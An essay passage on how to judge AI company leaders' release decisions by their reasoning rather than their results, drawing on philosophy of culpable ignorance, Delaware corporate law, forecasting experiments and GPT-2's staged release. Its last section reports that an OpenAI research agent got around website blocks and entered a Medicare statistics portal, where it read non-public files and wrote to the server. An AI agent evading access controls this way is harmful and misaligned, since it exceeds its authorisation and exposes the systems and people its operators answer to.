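The judge can't simply add the answers up into a score, because a leader who orders excellent tests and then ignores the results has reasoned badly, even if the first five answers are good. The judge also has to allow for the time the leader had. Someone with six months to plan a launch can commission outside experts, but someone with an hour to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving model can't.

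### A consistent choice from a mistaken belief

In the fourth step, releasing and delaying had equal expected losses when the chance of a flaw was 7.5%. Suppose that the evidence supported 10% but Drew sincerely believed 5%. At 5%, the expected loss was 2.5 for releasing and 3.5 for delaying, so releasing looked better to Drew by 1, when at the 10% the evidence supported it was worse by 1. Drew acted consistently with a mistaken belief, and the judge has to find out why the belief was mistaken.

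Suppose Ellis, who runs another company, faced the same choice, believed the 10% figure, and released anyway to collect a bonus. The two releases had the same expected effects, but Ellis fails the last of the six questions and Drew passes it. So if Drew was at fault, it was earlier, in how Drew arrived at 5%.

A judge should be careful before accusing anyone of Ellis's fault, because the threshold depends on other beliefs too. Releasing has the lower expected loss if

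chance of a flaw < cost of delay / (50 × chance that a delay would catch the flaw)

With a cost of 3 and an 80% chance of catching the flaw, the threshold is 7.5%. A leader who thought the staff would catch only half of all flaws would have a threshold of 12%, so releasing would be consistent with accepting the 10% estimate. A leader under investigation can claim to have held whichever belief makes the decision look consistent, so the judge should accept the claim only if something written before the release supports it.

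Drew could have ended up believing 5% in many ways. Drew may never have opened the test report, or the staff may have made an arithmetical mistake that no chief executive would have caught. Drew may also have halved the staff's estimate because they always exaggerated. If they had given 10% for each of the last twenty models and only one had a flaw, halving it was sensible, and the evidence arguably supported 5% after all. But Drew may instead have halved it because 10% would have meant missing the launch date, which would be wishful thinking.

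### Culpable ignorance

Not knowing what a report contains is often an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button he takes to be a light switch. The button starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems blameless, unless he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a conspicuous sign above the button. In either case he is guilty of *culpable ignorance*, which means not knowing something he ought to have found out. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act", because it leaves the person in the dark about what they do next.

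Drew's benighting act would be leaving the report unopened. But Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have each defended an argument that makes it hard to blame Drew for that. They hold that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance itself. Since nobody can simply decide what to believe, that blame must come from something they did earlier, such as skipping the report. If they didn't realise that skipping it was wrong, they are to blame for skipping it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too. Blame must therefore trace back to an act that the person believed, at the time, to be wrong all things considered.

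Perhaps Drew relied on a two-page summary because the company had always worked that way, and Drew had never seen a problem with it. On this view, Drew is blameless unless the judge can find an earlier wrong that Drew committed knowingly. Such wrongs are probably rare and certainly hard to prove, so most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unjustified. Ellis would still be to blame, even if Ellis later showed that the 10% estimate came from poor data. Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman didn't strictly know that it was arsenic, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist, but he believed it was, and he is as much to blame as if he had known.

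Most philosophers reject the argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong. Alexander Guerrero says a person can be to blame for an act even if they only suspect that it might well be wrong. On his view, Drew would be to blame for relying on the summary while suspecting that it left out something important.

William FitzPatrick gives the example of Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick argues that Potter is to blame if his ignorance comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness, and if someone with his abilities and opportunities could reasonably have been expected to do better. Levy replies that Potter doesn't regard these traits as vices, so his own beliefs give him no reason to correct them. According to Wieland's *Ethics of ignorance* (2020), the main rival to the strict view is that people are culpable whenever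 their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. A judge who held that view would ask whether Drew would have opened the report if it had been about risks to the company's profits.

George Sher thinks people can be to blame without any ill will or earlier fault. In his example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she picks up her children from school. An unexpected dispute there takes hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Sher holds that she is to blame because she could and should have remembered. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame her because they infer from the bad result that she didn't care enough, which would resemble the errors described in the third step. But an experiment by Samuel Murray and colleagues suggests that people mainly consider whether she had an adequate opportunity to remember.

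Someone judging AI executives can often avoid choosing between these theories, because the executives usually know they are taking a risk. In the Blog of the APA, Frye uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between *conscious ignorance* (what we know we don't know) and *opaque ignorance* (what we can't yet imagine). Everyone in the industry knows that models can fail when conditions differ from their training data, and that nobody can reliably explain a particular output. A leader who releases a model without reading its test report is therefore ignoring a known gap, and only the strictest theory might excuse that. If nothing suggests that Drew suspected a gap, the verdict depends on the theory, and the judge should say which one they are using.

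Opaque ignorance is a better excuse, but it doesn't settle whether someone is to blame. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a good care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter argues that the people who decided to delegate the lifting to a robot are still responsible, even though they didn't foresee the accident. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether they were negligent and whether the robot's purpose justified the risk. On this view, even if Drew proves that the flaw was unforeseeable, Drew still has to show that the model was worth the risk of harms that nobody could list in advance.

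### A good choice for bad reasons

Bad reasoning can lead to the right decision, as with Ames's unopened test report in the first step. Suppose Drew releases every model without ever looking at the evidence.

Over ten models, the losses from this habit add up. Suppose eight have a 5% chance of a flaw and two have a 30% chance. Drew's policy gives a total expected loss of 8 × 2.5 + 2 × 15 = 50. A leader who read the reports would delay the two dangerous models, for a total of 8 × 2.5 + 2 × 6 = 32. Drew makes the right choice eight times out of ten but is still a much worse person to have in charge than that leader. A board deciding whether Drew should stay therefore has good reason to examine Drew's reasoning even when it has no complaint about the decision.

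Praise also depends on reasons. If Drew delays a launch to coincide with a trade fair, and the staff happen to find a disastrous flaw in the meantime, few people would praise Drew for preventing the disaster. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave intention out of their formula for blame, but they give no praise for a good outcome that the person didn't intend. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the action not affected it. Drew would have delayed for the trade fair even if the delay had done nothing for safety, so Drew didn't intend to prevent the disaster.

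The simple test fails if Drew cared about both outcomes and either alone would have been reason enough to delay, because Drew would still have delayed for the other. The full definition considers the outcomes together, so it allows that Drew intended both if Drew would have released at once if delaying had helped with neither.

The last of the six questions has an awkward exception. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he is wrongly stealing from Jim's owner. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he can't put it into words. Paulina Sliwa disagrees because Huck doesn't know that he is doing the right thing, and Zimmerman thinks Huck is to blame. An executive is in a similar position if they delay a release out of concern for strangers while believing that duty to shareholders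 requires going ahead. The executive has acted inconsistently, but a judge who agrees with Arpaly shouldn't count that against them.

### The business judgment rule

American company law has a well-developed version of the reasoning standard. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision was best for the company. Anyone who sues them has to overcome that presumption.

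The protection covers even decisions that a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious." Under *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 Delaware decision, such a judgment gives no ground for holding directors liable, as long as their process was rational or they made a good-faith effort to serve the company. The court reasoned that judges and juries are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that investors would suffer in the long run if they tried. It quoted Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, who asked, "Must a director guarantee that his judgment is good?" The court also pointed out that shareholders who want better judgment can elect better directors.

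Directors have to inform themselves. In the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had agreed to sell it for $55 a share. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had proposed that price to the buyer after calculating what a buyer could afford to finance rather than what the company was worth. He called a board meeting for the next day without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes, and they had no documents to study. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, and nobody asked him why. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, before any director had read it.

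The Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent because of how they had reached the decision, even though the outside directors were highly qualified and included four chief executives and a former business school dean. It refused to count what they learned over the next four months as part of the basis for their decision that Saturday. A court that judged by results might have been lenient, because the shares had been trading at about $38 and holders of nearly 70% of them later voted for the sale.

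*Caremark* adds that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them. Employees had got the healthcare company into serious legal trouble, and shareholders accused the board of failing to watch them. The court said that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show bad faith, and it found almost no evidence of one. The size of the company's losses did not change that conclusion. If AI companies were held to a similar standard for safety, a board with no way of hearing about failed safety tests would be in trouble, but a board whose sound reporting system missed one report would not.

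The rule has limits that matter when using it as a model. It doesn't normally protect a decision in which most of the directors had a conflicting interest. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that such directors generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair. Directors also can't rely on the rule if they exercised no judgment. In a Disney case, the Delaware Courts treated a claim that directors had abdicated all responsibility for an important decision as a direct challenge to their good faith.

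Winning under the rule also doesn't prove good reasoning. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* distinguishes the *standard of conduct*, which describes what directors should do, from the *standard of review*, the test a court applies. Delaware expects directors to be careful, but its courts intervene only when directors depart drastically from what a careful person would do. Companies can also adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. A board that accepted Drew's 5% without asking where it came from might therefore owe no damages and still deserve severe criticism.

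Most importantly, the rule governs what directors owe to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders choose the directors and share in the profits when a gamble succeeds. The hospital patients in Ames's case did neither, so the argument that they should have elected someone better does not apply to them. A careful process may be a complete defence against investors who lost money, but people whom the company put in danger are also entitled to ask whether the decision itself was reasonable.

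### Judging people by process or by results

Even if good reasoning is what deserves credit, it may not follow that companies should reward leaders for their reasoning and ignore their results. Psychologists have compared *process accountability*, in which people have to justify how they reached a decision, with *outcome accountability*, in which they answer only for how it turned out. Earlier laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability. People who had to answer for outcomes tended to stick with failing investments and to think in less complex ways. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews this research and points out blind spots in it.

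The benefit of process accountability may depend on the task, however. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability consistently improved judgments in relatively simple tasks, where each clue counted separately, but the advantage didn't carry over to complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Deciding whether a new AI model is safe is surely closer to the complex tasks.

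A much longer experiment ran in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their answers as often as they liked. Everyone had the same training, and the researchers then randomly assigned people to be judged on accuracy, process, or an equal mixture of both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half was based on trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written explanations were.

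The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
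|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

People held accountable for their process wrote the most persuasive explanations, but their forecasts were the least accurate, and the gap grew as the tournament went on. People held accountable for both process and accuracy did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone. The differences between individuals were smaller than those between the groups' averages. When readers changed a forecast, it improved about 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from.

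This is good evidence against rewarding process alone when people make many forecasts and soon learn the answers. AI leaders rarely work in those conditions. Drew may make only one release decision this dangerous in a year, and if the year ends without incident, Drew learns very little about whether 5% was right. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, gives another reason for caution. It found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

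The experiments also measured how to improve forecasts, not who deserves blame. They give no reason to judge Drew's single release by its result. They do support scoring a company's many small predictions, such as how often testers will find a certain kind of fault, while using the six questions for rare and dangerous decisions.

### Paperwork without thought

The obvious objection to the reasoning standard is that leaders can fake it. Once Drew knows that reviewers will look for alternatives, objections and probabilities, Drew can decide first and then have an assistant write a memo containing all three, which takes a minute with a language model. The estimate will be 7%, just under the threshold, and the objections will be easy to answer.

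Intelligence agencies have had a similar problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how politicians blame the agencies for failing to predict events that may have been unpredictable. They argue that this encourages "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". Procedures can do harm even when people follow them sincerely. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish between following the rules too closely and straying too far from them when conditions keep changing. A leader who completes every test on last year's list, but runs none for a danger that appeared this spring, has followed the rules too closely.

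A judge doesn't have to take the memo at face value. In *Van Gorkom*, the court said that directors need not buy an outside valuation. The directors in that case could have learned most of what they needed by asking the chief financial officer a few questions. A judge can likewise check whether anybody asked Drew's staff how they had reached their figure, and can ask the people who objected whether they ever got an answer.

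Another useful check is whether the process has ever changed anything. If a company has reviewed forty releases and never delayed or altered one, its models may be exceptionally safe, but the reviews are more likely a formality.

Stated probabilities can also be tested in bulk, which gives much better evidence about the quality of forecasts than a single result does. Suppose Drew's company gave each of forty models a 5% chance of having a flaw. About two should have one. If later testing finds flaws in eight, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because the chance of eight or more would be less than one in a thousand if the 5% figures were right and the flaws were independent.

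These checks make faking harder but not impossible. A company that makes only a few large decisions has no long record to score, and one that never looks for flaws after release will appear to have forecast them perfectly. In the tournament, the least accurate group also gave the most persuasive explanations, so a judge who finds a memo impressive should still ask what Drew would have done if its conclusion had been the opposite.

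### What published safety frameworks reveal

Outsiders seldom see internal memos, but they can read a company's *safety framework*, which describes how the company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), "large" means annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 1, 2027.

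California also requires a report for each new frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and describe how outsiders were involved. These documents are especially useful to a judge because they were written before the outcome was known. If Drew's framework called for a delay whenever the chance of a flaw was above 5%, and the tests supported an estimate of 10%, Drew has to explain going ahead anyway, against the company's own rule.

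In practice, few frameworks are that precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a leader who skipped those steps would hardly have broken a promise. It was also often unclear who had the final say.

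Some of the scores are low because the criteria are demanding. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and their actual practice may be better or worse. The scoring was finished before SB 53 took effect, so some frameworks may have improved since, but it also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A judge should therefore use the version of the framework in force on the day of the decision and check whether the company had recently relaxed it. A change in the threshold from 5% to 12% a week before Drew's release, for example, would need a very good explanation.

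Even a precise framework only describes how a company plans to decide, so it doesn't show whether Drew read the test report, who objected, or whether a bonus depended on the launch date. A transparency report shows more because it has to include results, but a summary can leave out the staff's doubts. Companies may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original information for five years. An inquiry that can demand the originals could compare them with the published versions, as long as it starts before the five years are up.

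## When nothing went wrong: lucky gambles and unfulfilled warnings

Outsiders who can't see a company's internal documents usually judge its leaders by their record. If Boyd releases models for years without a disaster, many people will conclude that Boyd is careful. A good record is some evidence of care, but a disaster is much stronger evidence of recklessness.

### What an outcome is evidence of

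People who reject resultant moral luck can still be more suspicious of someone whose actions end badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an epistemic argument it finds in Nicholas Rescher, Norvin Richards and others. We rarely know how determined a would-be murderer was. If the victim dies, we have some evidence that the killer had a complete plan and meant to carry it out, which we lack when the attempt fails. On this view, the death makes us more certain of the killer's guilt but doesn't increase it. If we knew that two people had the same intentions and commitment, we would no longer be inclined to judge them differently.

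The argument also works for risk, where we can put numbers on it. Suppose half of all AI leaders run a 5% risk of disaster with each release and the other half run a 1% risk. You know nothing else about a particular leader, whose next release ends in disaster. The chance that this leader is one of the riskier half is now

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 83%

If the release goes well, the chance is

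(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%

| What you have seen | Chance that the leader runs the 5% risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One disaster | 83% |
| One success | 49% |
| Twenty successes | 30% |
| Twenty successes, then a disaster | 69% |

A disaster is strong evidence that a leader is the riskier kind, because it is five times as likely with a riskier leader as with a safer one. A success is almost as likely with either, so it would take 72 in a row to bring the chance that a leader is the riskier kind below 5%. If all you know about Ames and Boyd is how their releases turned out, it is fair to suspect Ames of running the higher risk, but not to treat Boyd's one quiet year as a sign of care.

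Even the 30% gives many leaders too much credit, because the calculation treats every release as a separate test of the same danger. Twenty releases of weak models without incident provide little evidence about the safety of the first model that could help someone attack a hospital. If all twenty models had the same hidden flaw and no criminal happened to look for it, the releases were closer to one test than to twenty.

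Near misses are more useful because they happen more often. Suppose 50% of the riskier leaders' releases and 10% of the safer leaders' releases lead to some smaller failure, such as a user getting past a safeguard without doing any damage. Five releases without such a failure would lower the chance that a leader is one of the riskier ones to about 5%. If you count only disasters, reaching 5% takes about seventy releases. The absence of near misses is evidence only if the company was looking for them.

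### Why the evidence counts for less once there is a file

The outcome is only a clue to how much risk a leader took, so it matters less when there is better evidence. Suppose a leader is equally likely to have run a 1% or a 5% risk of disaster. Reviewers read the leader's documents, and they call a decision careful in 90% of cases where the risk was 1% and in 10% of cases where it was 5%. If they call this decision careful, the chance that the leader ran the higher risk falls from 50% to 10%. A disaster then raises it to 36%, compared with 83% without the review. If the reviewers were right 99% of the time, their verdict would lower the chance to 1%, and a disaster would raise it to only about 5%. If the documents proved that the risk was 1%, a disaster would be no evidence of a higher one, because 1% risks sometimes end in disaster.

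These figures assume that the reviewers read the file without knowing the result. If they knew about the disaster, outcome bias may already have lowered their rating, and a judge who then adds the disaster as further evidence counts it twice.

An outcome can still justify reviewing the decision that led to it. If a model fails in a way that the test report ruled out, somebody should check whether the report was honest and complete. But a disaster can also show that the danger was greater than anyone could have known, which is a reason to change the safeguards but not to think worse of the leader. We know that Ames and Boyd had the same evidence and reasoned the same way, so the epistemic argument gives no grounds for judging them differently.

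### Gambling with what belongs to others

The arguments so far don't explain what is wrong with a successful gamble that everyone knows about. Williams's example of the trustee partly explains this. Suppose the trustee holds $1 million for some children and bets it all, with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it. On average, the children would end up with $1.2 million. He wins and gives them the full $2 million.

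When a trustee gambles with his beneficiaries' money and wins, they have gained, but they could still reasonably ask for another trustee. Although he hasn't miscalculated, the money wasn't his to bet, and winning doesn't change that. Williams says the trustee would be perfectly entitled to choose a risky strategy if only his own interests were at stake. An onlooker could then call him imprudent, but would have no grievance.

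The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a trustee can usually find a safe investment, while the head of an AI company may have no option that is safe for everyone. If a model would help doctors diagnose patients sooner, delaying it also puts people at risk, just as a trustee who kept the children's money in a drawer would let it lose value to inflation. So the trustee's duty can't be to avoid all risk, and is closer to taking the risks a cautious person would take on the children's behalf. Someone judging a release can ask whether the leader took the risk as a cautious guardian of the people exposed to it would, or bet on it like a card player with a good hand.

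Nagel thinks that success can justify starting a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime, but that some acts are too risky for any result to excuse. He doesn't say where that limit lies, and the trustee example suggests that a percentage alone couldn't define it. A person may accept a 40% chance of losing all their own savings, but it would be outrageous for a trustee to take that chance with a child's. The limit also seems to depend on whether the people at risk had any say, and on whether there was a safer way to get most of the benefit. Bad odds are easier to defend for a revolutionary whose followers already suffer under the regime and choose to join than for an executive who could have waited two weeks.

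### Does risk alone wrong anyone?

Some philosophers would say that the lucky gambler has wronged nobody. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger, pulls the trigger, hears a click and leaves. The stranger wakes up unhurt and never finds out. It is hard to say what she has lost. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that being exposed to a risk is not in itself a harm. A probability often reflects only how little someone knows, and anyone who had seen where the bullet was would have put her chance of dying at zero. Also, if every risk wronged the people exposed to it, every driver would wrong thousands of pedestrians a year.

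On this view, Boyd may be a reckless person, but the patients whose hospital the criminals never attacked have nothing to complain about.

Claire Finkelstein replies that exposure to risk is a harm, because people have an interest in being safe as well as in being unhurt. They pay for smoke alarms and move away from dangerous factories. The natural answer is that they do these things because they fear fires and poisoning, so it doesn't follow that the risk is bad for someone who escapes both.

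John Oberdiek argues instead that imposing a risk takes away safe options. If someone buries mines in a field you cross every day, you have fewer safe paths than before, even if by luck you never step on a mine. This account explains why people can complain about a risk that interfered with their plans. It fits the hospital patients quite well, since they could no longer choose a hospital safe from this kind of attack, but it fits the sleeping stranger less well, because she wasn't choosing anything.

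Hansson's principle from the fourth step answers the worry about drivers more easily. It can allow ordinary driving but not what the man with the revolver does, because the stranger gets nothing in return for the risk.

A judge can criticise Boyd without settling this dispute. Even if the sleeping stranger has no complaint, the man who pulled the trigger did something terrible, and a police officer who saw him would be right to arrest him. If risk alone wrongs nobody, then Boyd has no victims, which matters for apologies and compensation but doesn't show that Boyd was right to refuse the tests.

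### Gambles whose failure leaves nobody to judge

Some people defend judging by results on practical grounds. Leaders who know that they will be blamed for disasters, the argument goes, will take care to avoid them, and nobody has to spend months reading their emails. The strength of this incentive is roughly

chance of disaster × chance that someone can impose a penalty afterwards × size of the penalty

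For an ordinary accident, the middle term may be close to 1. If the disaster is human extinction, it is zero, because nobody will be left to hold an inquiry, and the threat of one can't influence anybody who thinks clearly beforehand. If the gamble succeeds, plenty of people will be alive to praise the winner. A public that judged only by results would therefore offer a leader fame for winning such a bet and no punishment for losing it.

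The leader would die too, but how much that deters them depends on how likely they think disaster is and how much they value their own life. A leader who puts the risk at 1% and longs to be the person who built the first superhuman AI may think the bet is worth taking. It may be reasonable for them to risk their own life this way, but that does not entitle them to risk everyone else's life.

A disaster can weaken the incentive without killing everyone. In Drew's case, a disaster costs 100 and a delay costs 3. If Drew's company must pay the full cost of any disaster, it expects to lose 5 by releasing and 4 by delaying, so it delays. Now suppose the company is worth only 10 and goes bankrupt after paying that much. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if it releases, and 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 3.1 if it delays. A company that cared only about money would release the model, even though releasing it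 still has the higher total expected loss.

Survival isn't reliable evidence either. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that nobody can find in their own history a catastrophe that killed all observers, so a clean record may make such catastrophes look rarer than they are. Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, reject this reasoning. Even if survival counts like any other success, one success lowered the chance that a leader was the riskier kind by only about one percentage point.

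So for gambles of this kind, blame and penalties can only deter if they come before the outcome. People would have to criticise, fine or stop a leader who is taking the risk, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. That is unpopular because critics have no disaster to point to.

### How risky conduct can look skilful for years

The same problem exists in a milder form wherever losses are rare and large. Managers who share in the gains but not the losses, and who are judged only on past performance, have an incentive to choose strategies that bring steady small gains and hide the risk of a huge loss (Taleb and Sandis, 2013, *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*).

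Suppose one fund manager earns 3 a year for investors without fail. Another earns 5 in most years but has a 2% chance each year of losing 200. On average, the risky strategy earns

0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 200 = 0.9

a year, which is far worse than 3. But it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a loss, and a 67% chance of going twenty. In all those years the risky manager looks like the more talented one.

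The risky manager can also expect to earn more. If each manager takes a tenth of any yearly profit and loses the job after a disaster, the safe one earns 3 over ten years, while the risky one can expect about 4.5. Taleb and Sandis point out that managers don't pay a share of the losses. They also warn that outsiders can't estimate the odds of very rare losses from past results, and that a small error in a model can turn an estimate of one in a million into one in fifty.

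AI companies can be in the position of the risky manager without anyone meaning to deceive. A company that skips slow tests will release models sooner, win customers and attract investors. If skipping the tests causes a disaster only once in fifty releases, the company will probably spend years as an example for its more cautious competitors to follow.

Taleb and Sandis would require anyone who might harm others to be exposed to some of the damage. They cite the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, under which a builder would die if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner, though Taleb and Sandis would accept payment instead. This exposure discourages people from hiding risks they know about. It also removes incompetent people over time, as crashes remove bad drivers from the road. An AI executive's bonus, for example, could depend on what happens over the following ten years. But removing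 bad drivers this way works only because each crash leaves most other road users alive, so the same process can't protect against a disaster that society wouldn't survive. Taleb and Sandis concede that a chief executive who understands risk poorly may take more of it even with a personal stake. They also hold that when a whole system is at risk, certain people should never make some decisions.

### Precautions that look foolish afterwards

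Cautious leaders have the opposite problem, because a delay that is right on average will look like a waste in most individual cases, as the fifth step showed. When a disaster that someone warned about doesn't happen, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was never likely, whether it was likely but failed to happen by luck, or whether the precautions prevented it.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version and held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that other researchers couldn't check its results. OpenAI released larger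 versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is much weaker than the models of 2026, so it is easy to find the episode funny.

The absence of misuse is weak evidence against the decision, for the same reason that one success is weak evidence for a risky leader. A 10% chance of serious misuse would have justified some precautions, even though nine times out of ten there would have been none. A fairer judge would consider what OpenAI could have known in February 2019. Few people had seen what strangers would do with such a model, and OpenAI could publish it later, as it did, but could not take it back once it was out. Waiting also gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text and let OpenAI watch for misuse of the smaller versions.

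Some serious criticisms of OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-2's release don't depend on hindsight. Delay is less useful if others can soon build the same thing, and in August 2019 two young researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size. OpenAI could have expected something like that. It might also have asked outsiders to assess the danger before announcing that danger to the press. Defenders of the decision have to resist hindsight too. Later language models filled parts of the internet with machine-written spam, but they were much more capable, so they don't show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

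Voters seem to reward politicians more for responding to disasters than for preparing for them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. Many voters probably never noticed the preparation, whereas people remember who helped them after a flood, so the finding doesn't show that voters thought preparation was foolish. Either way, politicians have more incentive to respond to disasters than to prepare for them. A board gives its managers the same incentive if it promotes whoever handled the last crisis best without asking who prevented one.

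A quiet year counts more heavily against a warning the more confident the warning was. Suppose you think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 50% and one who puts it at 5%. After one quiet year, the chance that the more worried forecaster is right falls to 34%, and after five it is about 4%. If their estimates were 5% and 1% instead, five quiet years would lower that chance only from 50% to 45%. So people who confidently predict disaster can and should lose credibility quickly when it doesn't happen. A few good years can't refute those who warn of a small chance of a very large loss, so it is especially important to ask how they arrived at their figure.

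### A breach that did little damage

People rarely condemn an AI company when almost nobody was hurt, but this happened in Australia in 2026. According to the transcript of the Australian prime minister's *Press conference* (2026) on September 24, an OpenAI research team had asked an internal AI agent on June 18 to research public spending on medicine. Websites repeatedly blocked the agent, but it found a way around the blocks. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and wrote files to the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that any individual had been affected, but called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

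His deputy, Richard Marles, said that the files held aggregated medical statistics and that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). So the verdict can't have been mainly about harm. The risk OpenAI took in June could have justified it, and so could the way it told the government.

The complaint about disclosure is the easiest to support. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days, and seems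 to have been unaware of it for up to 55.

These periods call for different criticisms. During the 55 days, OpenAI's fault, if any, was failing to notice what its own agent had done, which would be culpable ignorance if it ought to have been watching such runs more closely. During the 29 days, OpenAI knew but waited to tell the agencies. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give them a detailed account. OpenAI accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

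That reason is not absurd, since a hasty report might have been wrong. But a short warning would have taken little effort, and someone else might have found the hole in the portal while OpenAI was investigating. Waiting was therefore the worse choice by the expected-effect standard, even though nobody else is reported to have used the hole. Criticism of the delay is partly about the risk of leaving the hole open, so it would have been just as fair if the agent had read only public files.

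The decision to run the agent at all is harder to judge. Information Age reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and that it had already tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another Australian agency. The portal it did get into held statistics rather than patients' records, which was partly luck. But to call the June run reckless, a judge would need to know what OpenAI's staff then expected such an agent to do when a website blocked it, and whether they could have kept it off live government sites. A better-known incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to carry out its review, happened in July, so it can't count against a decision made in June. It does count when judging how closely OpenAI should have watched its agents afterwards.

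The breach is still good evidence about the future because it was a near miss. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about the country's preparedness than for its immediate effects. The review called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese likewise said in November that the direct implications had been minor but that there might be more serious ones in other areas.

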